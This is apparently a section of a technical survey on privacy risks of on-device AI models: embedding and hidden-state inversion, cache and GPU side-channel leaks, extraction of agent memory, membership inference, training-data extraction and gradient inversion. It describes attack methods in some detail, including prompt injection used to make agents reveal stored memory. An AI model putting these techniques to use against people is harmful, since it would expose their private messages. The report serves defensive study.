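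Suppose an attacker obtains the embedding of the sister's text message. Call the message x and the encoder (the model that computes embeddings) f. The attacker has e = f(x) and wants x. Nobody has a formula for running f backwards, but the attacker can search for a text x̂ whose own embedding is as close as possible to e:

x̂ = the text that maximises cos(f(x̂), e)

The cosine measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is 1 when they match.

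An attacker can't recover a message from its embedding by trying every possible message, because there are too many. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes Vec2Text, a method that narrows the search with two trained models. The first guesses a text from the embedding alone. The second revises the guess many times, each time comparing the embedding of the current guess with the target embedding.

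One of the researchers' examples was a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and birthplace. The second guess's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original's, but the day and the town were still wrong. Only the fourth guess matched the sentence exactly. A rough reconstruction of a text message might therefore reveal that the sister had received an alarm code but get the digits wrong.

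Results depended heavily on the length and type of text. OpenAI's encoder is a cloud service, and the researchers ran GTR-base on their own computers, so none of these ran on a phone.

| Encoder and text | Length in tokens | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 92% |
| GTR-base, clinical notes | Up to 32 | 26% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | About 32 | 61% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | About 81 | 8% |

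The 92% figure is for text similar to the attack's training data. Exact recovery was far lower for clinical notes, but the attack still recovered 89% of the full names in them (invented names standing in for real ones). The exact-recovery rate can therefore understate the loss of privacy. The 32-token length is roughly 25 words, about the size of an ordinary text message. A long email would be much harder to reconstruct from a single embedding.

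The attacker needs access to the encoder both to create training examples and to check guesses. When the attack model was trained without the ability to embed its guesses, exact recovery after 50 rounds fell from 52% to 4%. Money and computing time are smaller obstacles. At 2023 prices, embedding five million passages with OpenAI's encoder cost about $35, and the slowest attack model took about two days to train on four GPUs. OpenAI sells access to its encoders, but someone who copied a phone's search index would have to find a way to run that phone's encoder.

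### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work reduces what the attacker needs. *ALGEN* (2025) works with a small number of leaked samples, whereas Vec2Text used millions of training examples. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) doesn't require a new attack model for each encoder, but it recovers a text's meaning more reliably than its exact words. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes another method, Zero2Text, that requires neither training nor leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. All three methods still need to query the encoder.

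*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates embeddings from one encoder's format into another's, so an attacker can analyse them without running the original encoder. The translations preserved enough meaning to infer attributes of a document, including medical concepts that never appeared in the method's training data. Reconstructions of the full text were imperfect, but for a phone's owner, having a stranger learn the diagnosis in a message could be nearly as bad as having them read the message.

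Attackers can still recover text from the embeddings of newer commercial encoders. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) adapted Vec2Text to cloud encoders from OpenAI and Mistral and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered a text exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Encoder | Health-related prompts | General instructions |
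|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |

The health prompts were questions and instructions of the kind people type into a chatbot, not medical records. Many may have followed familiar patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which might explain why they were easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes trained the attack only once per encoder, so the ranking of the three encoders is uncertain.

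A more patient attacker could probably do better than these rates, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time. In the original Vec2Text tests on Wikipedia text, following several guesses at once raised exact recovery from 41% to 92%.

### Recovering a prompt from a model's predictions

Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that these probabilities contain traces of the whole prompt. When they replaced one word early in a passage with a synonym, the most likely next tokens could stay nearly the same, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens changed.

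Researchers trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from one full set of the next-token probabilities that a language model produced in response. When tested on Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the trained model recovered 27% of prompts exactly. These prompts were at most 64 tokens long and came from the same collection as the training examples. On two other sets of prompts, the rate fell to 11% and 6%.

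Few services give outsiders the full set of probabilities. Some let customers raise or lower the chance of a chosen token, and Morris, Zhao and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this to work out the probabilities one at a time. If each took ten queries, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would require 320,000 queries, all with the same hidden prompt. An attacker could conceivably do this to recover a company's fixed instructions to its chatbot, but not a phone assistant's context, which changes with every request.

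*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) used the probabilities from several successive tokens to exactly recover 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods. On one test, the exact-recovery rate rose from 17% to 60%. Access to the probabilities is therefore a bigger risk than the 2023 figures suggested.

Other researchers use only the text of an answer, which is much easier to get. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) does this but assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to write backwards from a response to its prompt, without the weights. It counts any prompt that would produce a similar response as a success. That is a weak test for privacy, because an answer such as "She lands at 18:05" fits many different messages from the sister.

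An ordinary app that calls a phone's on-device model gains little from any of these methods, since the app wrote the prompt. They would be useful to the app if the assistant added private context that the app could not see. Someone who receives a reply that an assistant drafted from the owner's messages could also use them, but would have only one short text to work from.

### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

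Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the context. Many steps in this computation can give the same output for different inputs, so it seemed plausible that two different prompts could produce the same hidden state. If they did, nobody could tell from that state which prompt had produced it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens in standard language models. Their proof has three steps:

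1. Take any two different prompts and consider the distance between their final hidden states as the model's weights vary. This distance changes so smoothly that it must either be zero for all weights or be zero only on a vanishingly small set of them.
2. The researchers constructed weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Developers start training from random weights, and the probability that these fall in the vanishingly small set is zero.
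3. Ordinary training cannot move the weights into that set either.

The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of hidden states from 100,000 real prompts and found no two that matched.

The proof shows that the final hidden state identifies the prompt, but it doesn't provide a quick way to recover the prompt from that state. Similarly, a file's cryptographic fingerprint is unique for practical purposes, but nobody can compute the file from it. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SIPIT, requires the model's weights and the hidden state of every token at one layer, not just the final state.

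With this information, recovery is straightforward because the state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Once the attacker knows the first few tokens, they can try candidates for the next one until the computed state matches the one they have. With GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered 10-token prompts from compressed models with 7 and 8 billion weights, in about two and nine minutes respectively. It still works when the states contain small errors, provided each error is less than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates.

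The proof shows that text can in principle be recovered from one state, but the working algorithm requires an attacker to have already obtained many. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work. They did not specify how an attacker would get the states, though they suggest a leaked cache or a computation shared between machines.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also treats language models as invertible when the inputs are real texts, which is what an assistant receives. It describes typical models as not strictly invertible because different lists of arbitrary numbers can give a model the same output. Its practical test is whether someone can find a function that reverses the model.

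### Leaks from caches

Assistants don't normally expose their hidden states, but the cache that lets a model avoid reprocessing earlier text contains closely related numbers. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways an attacker who has already captured this cache can reconstruct the user's input. The first uses the model's weights to calculate backwards from the cache. The second generates caches for candidate texts until one matches. In the third, the attacker adds an instruction that gets the model to repeat the text the cache represents.

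Some cloud services can also leak private text because they share cached work between customers. If two prompts begin the same way, the service can reuse the first customer's cache for the second. *CachePrune* (2026) explains how an attacker with only an ordinary account can submit guesses, detect which ones trigger reuse, and gradually reconstruct someone else's prompt. Keeping each customer's cache separate blocks this attack, but it takes more memory and loses much of the speed that caching provides.

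### Leaks from a phone's chips

A phone's graphics processor often does much of the computation for an on-device model. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some graphics processors did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. They observed the flaw on devices including an iPhone 12 Pro and two Android phones with Qualcomm chips.

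But the researchers demonstrated the eavesdropping on a desktop computer with a large AMD graphics card. They ran an open model with 7 billion weights and replaced part of its software with their own more efficient code. A second program collected enough leftover data to reproduce the chatbot's answers with only occasional errors.

On phones, the researchers could not run the spying app's graphics work in the background while another app was in use. The leak worked only if the two apps ran side by side or the spying app quickly replaced the other on screen. By January 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, and Qualcomm had released a patch for some devices. *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference* (2024) describes how someone could use a similar flaw to steal an on-device model's cache and reconstruct a conversation. The paper proposes a protection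 against this attack but does not demonstrate the theft on a phone assistant.

*SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that works without reading another program's data. It ran on a Mac with Apple's M1 chip, whose main and graphics processors share a memory cache. A background program without special privileges filled the cache with its own data, then measured which parts another program had displaced. The pattern revealed which entries a language model had looked up in its table of tokens, and so which words a prompt might contain.

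The experiments used two small open models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, and prompts about diseases or company shares. The attack identified the disease or share in 76–81% of prompts when the spying program used only the main processor, and in 91–95% when it could also use the graphics processor. The attack also recovered up to 89% of the tokens in the models' answers.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Each prompt contained exactly one term from a list of 1,000 diseases or 100 shares. The attacker had the same list and the same model, and could record the model's memory patterns beforehand. RSAC found that apps apparently can't access the weights of Apple's on-device model, which would make this preparation harder, and iOS limits what apps can do in the background. The result shows that a local model can leak words through shared hardware, but Xu and colleagues did not test an iPhone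 or Apple's model.

### Getting an assistant to reveal its memory

Because saved memory is usually text, an attacker only has to get the assistant to output it. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on two agents, one for hospital records and one for online shopping. Both used GPT-4o, a cloud model, and each had 200 past queries in memory. For each new request, the agents searched for similar past queries and added them to the context as examples.

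The attacker could only send requests. Thirty requests for the stored examples extracted 50 queries from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The agents had retrieved 55 and 27 different queries from memory, so the attacker obtained almost every query that entered the context. The memory search limited the leak far more than the model did. When the researchers changed the hospital agent's search to match queries by meaning instead of spelling, 30 requests extracted only 20 to 27 queries.

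On a personal phone, memory normally holds the owner's conversations, and a stranger cannot send the assistant requests directly. Someone holding the unlocked phone could, but might find it easier to read the conversation history. A remote attacker would need to use prompt injection.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, comes closest to a real phone assistant. It demonstrates that Google's cloud-based Gemini, with access to tools and saved memory, can leak data to a third party. It also finds that what agents store can differ from what they show users. If so, users can't reliably delete a memory, because they may not know it exists.

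The Gemini leak involved saved memory, not text reconstructed from numerical representations. None of the studies described here reconstructed private text from the embeddings, hidden states or cache of a phone assistant that people use.

### Who could obtain the numbers on a phone

An attack on a phone therefore depends mostly on obtaining the embeddings or internal states. The table lists the likely access of four kinds of attacker. These are judgements based on how phones separate apps and encrypt storage, not on tests.

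| Attacker | Embeddings in the search index | Hidden states and caches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app (A1) | Only embeddings it computed itself, unless a flaw lets it read other apps' data | Only through a hardware leak |
| Malware without full control (A6) | Those in files that its permissions cover | Mainly through a hardware leak, or in files it can read |
| Forensic examiner (A4) | Probably all, after unlocking the phone or decrypting a copy that includes the index | Any that the phone saved to storage; those in working memory may be gone |
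| Cloud operator (A5) | Only those that the phone or an app uploads | Those its servers compute, unless technical protections prevent access |

An examiner who can decrypt the search index can probably decrypt the sister's messages too, and would then have no reason to reconstruct them imperfectly from embeddings. Similarly, a cloud server that computes hidden states must have the request itself in memory. Inversion therefore usually adds nothing for these two attackers while the original text is available.

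The objection does not hold for an ordinary app that exploits a hardware leak, because the phone stops the app from reading the original messages. But the published evidence for this attack comes from computers running open models, and phones impose extra restrictions. Malware can read the owner's messages directly if its permissions cover them. Inversion helps it only if the derived data has weaker protection than the text.

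Inversion also matters when the original text has been deleted. If the owner deletes the text containing the alarm code but the search index keeps its embedding, an examiner could learn something from the index that the Messages app no longer contains. Chung and Badhe's audit does not show whether this happens on any phone.

In other cases, only the derived data leaves the phone. An app might keep the owner's notes on the device but upload their embeddings to another company's search service. Morris and colleagues describe search databases that receive embeddings but never the text. Elaasar and Lopes warn that an organisation might store only embeddings to limit the data it holds, but that an attacker could still recover text from them. A system that splits a model between a phone and a server could expose hidden states in the same way. The updates that phones send during federated learning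 raise a related problem.

Such an upload is probably the most realistic way for a phone owner to be exposed to embedding inversion. The company receiving the data doesn't need malware or access to the phone, and it may be able to query the encoder if the app uses a commercial one. An app could then truthfully say that the text of messages never leaves the phone and still mislead users about their privacy.

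### Protecting stored representations

The simplest rule is to protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from, as both Morris and colleagues and *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* recommend. On a phone, this would mean giving a message's embedding the same encryption and app permissions as the message, and deleting the embedding whenever the owner deletes the message. Nikolaou and colleagues similarly argue that hidden states should carry the same legal obligations as the user's prompt.

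Another approach is to add random noise to each embedding:

stored embedding = f(x) + λ × random noise

The value of λ sets the amount of noise. In the Vec2Text study, a λ of 0.01 reduced search quality by only about 2%, while a score for how much the reconstructed text overlapped with the original fell to 13% of its previous value. But that attack was designed for embeddings without noise. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* reports that its method still works unless the noise is strong enough to harm search, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a model to remove the noise before reconstructing the text. Noise may still defeat a simple attack, but it is a poor reason to leave an index unencrypted or to upload it.

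Caches and graphics memory need protection for as long as they hold data. Private Cloud Compute's cache encryption should make a stolen copy useless without the phone's keys. For graphics processors, Sorensen and Khlaaf recommend clearing the fast memory after each job. Some software for AMD's processors already did this, but as a separate job, so a spying program could run before the memory was cleared.

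## Inferring what a shipped model was trained on

Unlike embeddings and caches, the weights of a shipped model contain no data from the owner's use of the phone. What an attacker can infer from them depends first on which texts the vendor trained the model on.

### Whose data trained the models

Apple trained its previous on-device model on about 14 trillion tokens, and a large share of the text came from web pages (Apple, 2025). In a January disclosure, Apple (2026) describes a filter that removes some personal information, such as social security and credit card numbers, from crawled pages, but doesn't say whether the filter also removes names, home addresses or phone numbers. People can object to Apple crawling pages, such as a blog, that contain their personal data, and the crawler skips pages that require a login.

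If Apple trained its current models without its users' private data, as it says, even a perfect attack on the on-device model in iOS 27 would reveal nothing about the owner's messages. It might still reveal public or licensed text about the owner, such as an old forum post.

*iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that since 14 September 2026, the setup screen for Siri AI has asked owners whether to share their text and audio from Siri, Dictation and Translate. Apple already collected this data from people who agreed, but it will now also use the data to train its foundation models, according to reports collected in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026). The models released that day cannot have been trained on anything shared through the new screen, but later models may have been.

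Apple's promise also covers only Apple's users. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled its current models from unspecified Gemini models, training them to imitate Gemini. If Gemini had memorised part of someone's chat, the text could in principle pass to Apple's models, but only if Gemini produced it during distillation. Nobody appears to have shown this happening.

Google trains on some user data. Chou and Chang (2026) report in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* that Google's next on-device model, Gemini Nano 4, is based on the open model Gemma 4. Google's European Union disclosure about Gemma 4, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), states that the company trains AI models on data from users of its products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps". Google uses the same wording for the cloud-based Gemini 3 Pro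 family. The wording is general, and neither disclosure gives the number of chats used to train a particular model. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* also found that Google does not disclose the sources of usage data for its flagship model.

Whether a private message could end up in Google's training data depends on how the phone's owner uses the assistant. Tasks that AICore handles stay on the phone, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. But if the owner pastes the same message into the Gemini app, Google may use the conversation to improve its generative models (Google, 2026).

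Outsiders cannot inspect either company's training data. Membership inference is one of the few ways they might test what the companies say about it.

### Guessing from how well the model predicts a text

Models tend to predict their training texts better than texts they have not seen, and most membership inference exploits this difference, as *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains. The usual measure is the model's loss. For a text x of n tokens, it is:

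L(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A low loss means the model predicted the text well. In the simplest test, the attacker sets a threshold τ and guesses "member" whenever L(x) < τ.

But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Almost any model would assign a low loss to "Happy birthday, hope you have a lovely day", and a text full of unusual names might get a high loss even if the model was trained on it.

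A better test compares the model with other models. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text in their training data and some without, and records the score (such as the loss) that each gives the text. The attacker then calculates how much better the target model's score fits the first group than the second:

Λ = p(score | in training) / p(score | not in training)

If the score is five times as likely among models that trained on the text as among models that didn't, Λ is 5. For the birthday message, both groups would produce similar scores, so Λ would be close to 1 and the attacker would learn almost nothing. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) developed this test, known as LiRA, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*.

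### What a "member" verdict is worth

Two rates describe a test's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test labels "member", and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels "member".

The chance that a "member" verdict is right depends on the test's true and false positive rates and on how many of the candidates are members. For illustration, suppose someone runs a test with a true positive rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 0.1% on a million texts.

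| | Half are members | One in 10,000 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members among the candidates | 500,000 | 100 |
| Members labelled "member" | 5,000 | 1 |
| Non-members labelled "member" | 500 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that a "member" verdict is right | 91% | 0.1% |

In both columns, a "member" verdict multiplies the odds of membership by 10 (1% ÷ 0.1%). This strongly supports a suspicion that was already reasonable, but a wild guess remains unlikely to be true.

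An attacker trying to guess a secret is usually in the second position. Suppose a model had trained on the text message with the four-digit alarm code, and an attacker tested the message with all 10,000 possible codes. At these rates, the test would flag about ten wrong codes and have only a 1% chance of flagging the right one.

### How well the attacks work on language models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced membership inference against machine-learning models, which aims to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). They trained "shadow" models to imitate the target. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could learn how its outputs for those records differed from its outputs for others. They tested the attack on models that classified shoppers by their purchases,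 each trained on 10,000 records. It was right 94% of the time on models trained with Google's cloud service and 74% of the time on those trained with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models are a much harder target. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five attacks on open models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, a range that includes phone-sized models. In most settings, the attacks barely beat guessing.

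Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons. The first is that developers train language models on huge collections and show them most texts only about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. The second is that people repeat themselves, so a text outside the training data often shares long passages with texts inside it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that a paraphrase in the training data can preserve someone's sensitive information without matching the original. Even a correct "non-member" verdict therefore does not guarantee that the information is absent.

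The attacks that Duan and colleagues tried were fairly weak, which left open whether stronger ones would succeed. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many reference models to run LiRA, a stronger attack, on language models with up to 1 billion weights. The attack worked, but in realistic settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random differences between training runs could also reverse many of its verdicts on individual texts.

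This reply supports the sceptics on the practical question. Hayes and colleagues could train reference models on the same kind of data as their targets. To do the same for Apple's model, an attacker would need data close to Apple's private training set and enough computing power to train on it repeatedly.

Apple's model is probably harder to attack than the models in either study, because it was trained on more data relative to its size. It had roughly 4,700 training tokens per weight, while an open model of similar size that Duan and colleagues tested had about 110. Each text was therefore less likely to leave a detectable trace in the weights, though nobody seems to have tested this on Apple's model.

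Attackers do better when they can test many texts from the same source. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2025), could detect whole documents and collections by combining weak evidence from many passages. If a blogger's 100 posts each gave a Λ of only 1.1, and the posts were independent evidence, the combined ratio would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. That would raise a one-in-10,000 suspicion to slightly better than even odds.

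The blogger could use this as evidence in a copyright dispute, but it would reveal little to a stranger because the posts were already public. Membership is more sensitive when being in the collection reveals something about a person, as with a hospital's patient records.

### Tests that only detect a text's date

Some studies have reported much better results than these, often because of a flaw in how they chose the texts. Researchers rarely know exactly what a company trained on, so they may take the shortcut of treating old web pages as members and pages written after the model's training as non-members.

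The two groups then differ in age as well as membership. Gemma 4's training data ends in January 2025. If a researcher compared pages from 2023 with pages from late 2026, a program that searched for the words "Siri AI" would identify many of the newer pages without using Gemma. A membership test might also score well by detecting the age of the pages rather than whether Gemma was trained on them. Duan and colleagues found that attacks that failed on texts from the same period appeared to succeed when the non-members were newer.

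Das, Zhang and Tramèr confirmed the problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). On several published test sets, simple methods that never used the model, such as looking for dates in the text, beat the best reported attacks. A fair test needs members and non-members from the same source and period, preferably divided at random before training. Outsiders can rarely arrange this for a vendor's model, so any confident claim that a phone's model was trained on a particular text is suspect.

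### Getting memorised text out of a model

Extraction reveals more than membership inference because the attacker gets the text itself. Researchers usually measure it with a 100-token passage, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. They give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

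The chance of an exact match is the product of the probabilities the model gives those 50 tokens. If each probability is 0.5, the product is less than one in a quadrillion. If each is 0.91, the product is about 1%, and 100 attempts have roughly a 60% chance of producing the passage at least once. An exact match is therefore good evidence of memorisation when the passage would otherwise be hard to predict.

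*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that a capable model can reproduce text it never trained on by copying it from the prompt. ChatGPT copied a piece of original prose just as well as a *Star Trek* quotation. The paper recommends comparing each result with similar text that was not in the training data.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported the best-known early attack in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, and used membership tests to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised. Of these, 604 contained text from the training data, and 16 of those included contact details for private individuals.

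In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported extracting more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. ChatGPT runs in the cloud, and its safety training had hidden much of what the model could recite. More recently, researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models with downloadable weights, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

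### Which texts a phone model is likely to memorise

Popular books are easy to extract partly because many copies and quotations of them exist online. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that, on average, models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

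Training data is also easier to extract from larger models. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues tested a family of models with up to 6 billion weights on passages that included many repeated ones. A model ten times larger could complete an extra 19% of the passages. Longer prompts also helped, with the largest model completing 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. An attacker who already has most of a document is therefore much better placed to get the rest.

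All this suggests that a phone's model memorises less than a large cloud model. Apple also removes near-duplicate texts from its training data, which should reduce memorisation further.

A rough calculation shows how little training text a phone model can store. Apple's 2025 on-device model has about 3 billion weights, which Apple compresses to about 2 bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total. At about 4 bytes per token, 14 trillion tokens of text would take up 56,000 gigabytes. Even if the weights stored only training text, compressed tenfold, they could hold only about 0.013% of it.

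*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and warns that these are averages for particular models and methods. Apple's model could not memorise even 0.1% of its training sequences unless much of its training text was repetitive.

A low average rate of memorisation doesn't protect someone whose details the model has memorised. If dozens of online directories copied the sister's phone number from a club's website, a model would be far more likely to memorise it than if it had appeared once. Removing duplicate pages might not help, because the directories could surround the number with different text.

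An attacker could usually find such a number more easily with a search engine, and a model may invent a plausible one. Extraction would matter more if the page had since disappeared, or if the text came from unpublished data that the vendor had licensed or bought.

### Whether copying the model off a phone helps

An app that receives only text from a model cannot directly calculate the model's loss. An attacker with a copy of the weights could calculate the loss on any text and the exact probability of any continuation, with no filters and no limit on attempts. The attacker would not need the victim's phone, because the same model is on the attacker's own.

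*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on AI models that run on mobile devices. Researchers have copied many models out of apps, either by finding unprotected files or by capturing an encrypted model from memory after the app decrypted it to run. But the survey calls model theft "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption and software. Even with the files, an attacker might not be able to rebuild a complete, working model.

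The survey offers little direct evidence about phone assistants. Most of the research it covers concerns image models, and its five attack categories do not include membership inference or training-data extraction. It also describes protecting language models by running them in an isolated part of the phone's processor, which delayed the first token by 5–28% in one system.

In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 of Apple's own model files and related items, mostly from system images that Apple distributes publicly. They found that 368 had readable weights. These belonged to small models for particular jobs, such as sorting text messages or predicting battery use. The readable weight files totaled about 370 megabytes, roughly half of what Apple's 3-billion-weight language model would need. RSAC's finding that apps apparently cannot access the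 language model's weights therefore still stands.

The small models may deserve more attention from privacy researchers. Apple's January disclosure covers only generative AI, so it omits the source of the examples used to train a text-message filter. If they included real messages, membership inference against the filter could matter more than the same attack on a model trained mostly on web pages. Agyemang and colleagues tested whether they could fool, alter or crash the models, but not whether the models revealed training data.

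Attackers may not need to copy Google's next on-device model, Gemini Nano 4, off a phone, because anyone can download the weights of Gemma 4, the model it is based on, and run these attacks on them. The results would apply to Gemini Nano 4 only as far as Google has left the underlying model unchanged. Even with this fuller access, attackers would still lack reference models trained on similar data, which is the main problem with membership inference.

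## Models trained on phone data and what they can leak

A vendor's original weights are the same on every phone, but some phone models also learn from what their owners type and say. If one of them trained on the text message with the alarm code, training-data inference could expose that private message as well as old web pages.

### Three ways to learn from phone data

A phone can fine-tune a model on its owner's data without sending the result anywhere. In federated learning, many phones train copies of the same model and a server combines their updates. A company can also collect statistics from phones and use them to guide a model that writes synthetic training text resembling what users write.

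| Arrangement | What leaves the phone | Where companies use it |
|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | Nothing | Personalised speech recognition |
| Federated learning | Changes to the weights or, in Google's newest system, encrypted training data | Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's QuickType keyboard |
| Statistics and synthetic text | Noisy answers or encrypted data | Apple's Genmoji (custom emoji), Gboard's proofreading |

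The three arrangements overlap. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Apple's federated system also led to models for Siri's personalised speech recognition. Apple's new opt-in sharing of Siri text and audio fits none of them, because it gives Apple the data itself.

Gboard is the best-documented case. Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025, all of its production language models trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy. The largest of these models that Daly and colleagues have trained with Google's newest system has 10 million weights, compared with 3 billion for the smaller of Apple's two on-device models. Gboard's models suggest and correct words, and they are not the models behind Gemini or Siri AI.

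### One round of federated learning

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Gboard's training worked at the time. Each round had five steps:

1. The server sends the current weights, θ₀, to at least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered network.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's typing. For each batch of text it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which changing each weight would raise the model's loss. It then moves the weights slightly the other way.
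3. The phone subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get its update, Δ = θ − θ₀. If the update's overall size ‖Δ‖ exceeds a cap C, the phone shrinks it to fit: Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C/‖Δ‖).
4. The server adds up the updates, adds random noise and divides by the number of phones.
5. The server applies the result to the weights and starts the next round.

Gboard's models trained for between 430 and 3,600 rounds. The noise had a standard deviation of 7C, where C is the most that any one phone could contribute. That much noise should hide one person's alarm code, but a phrase that thousands of people type can still stand out.

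However, the server adds the noise only after the updates arrive, so whoever runs the server can first see each phone's update without the noise, unless something else hides it.

### Rebuilding a message from an update

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that this can be enough to recover the training text. Their attacker has the model's weights W and a gradient ∇W that someone computed from private data. The attacker starts with a random input x′ and label y′ (the answer the model should have given), computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to bring the two gradients together:

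x*, y* = the x′ and y′ that minimise ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖²

If the gradients match, the invented input is probably close to the real one. The researchers tried this on BERT, an early language model, with three sentences from a conference website. The text started as gibberish. After 20 rounds of adjustment a few correct phrases had appeared, and after 30 the sentences were almost complete.

An update usually mixes several texts, which makes the search harder. A NeurIPS (2019) reviewer called the paper borderline, partly because the attack might not be plausible on such batches. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) explains that text is also harder to recover than images because it consists of separate tokens. An attacker can darken a pixel gradually but can't gradually change "alarm" into "flight".

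Newer attacks get around both problems by using the structure of the gradient. In some layers of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the gradient has the form

gradient = Zᵀ × E

where Z contains one list of numbers for each token in the text and E contains the error signals from training. Every column of the gradient is therefore a mixture of the lists for tokens that were really there. An attacker can check whether a candidate token's list fits among those mixtures and discard it if it doesn't.

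An attack called DAGER used this as a yes-or-no test, but even slight noise could make the test fail. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far each candidate is from fitting and searches for the smallest distance, one token at a time. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses similar clues to assemble candidate sentences, then picks the combination whose gradients add up most closely to the observed gradient.

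The table gives their results in ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original word order the reconstruction preserves. A score of 100 means a perfect match.

| Attack | Model | Texts in the update | Noise | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li, film reviews of up to 512 tokens | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 16 | None | 76 |
| Li and Li, two sets of short sentences | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 16 | None | 90 and 93 |
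| Kalikman and colleagues, 16 tokens each | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 1 | None | 99 |
| Kalikman and colleagues, 16 tokens each | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 8 | None | 92 |
| Kalikman and colleagues, 16 tokens each | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 1 | 0.001 | 68 |
| Kalikman and colleagues, 16 tokens each | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 8 | 0.001 | 18 |

Li and Li recovered some meaningful text even from updates that mixed 128 film reviews, so the reviewer's doubt about batches has proved wrong. They also recovered substantial information when the client trained for several steps before sending its update, as Gboard phones do.

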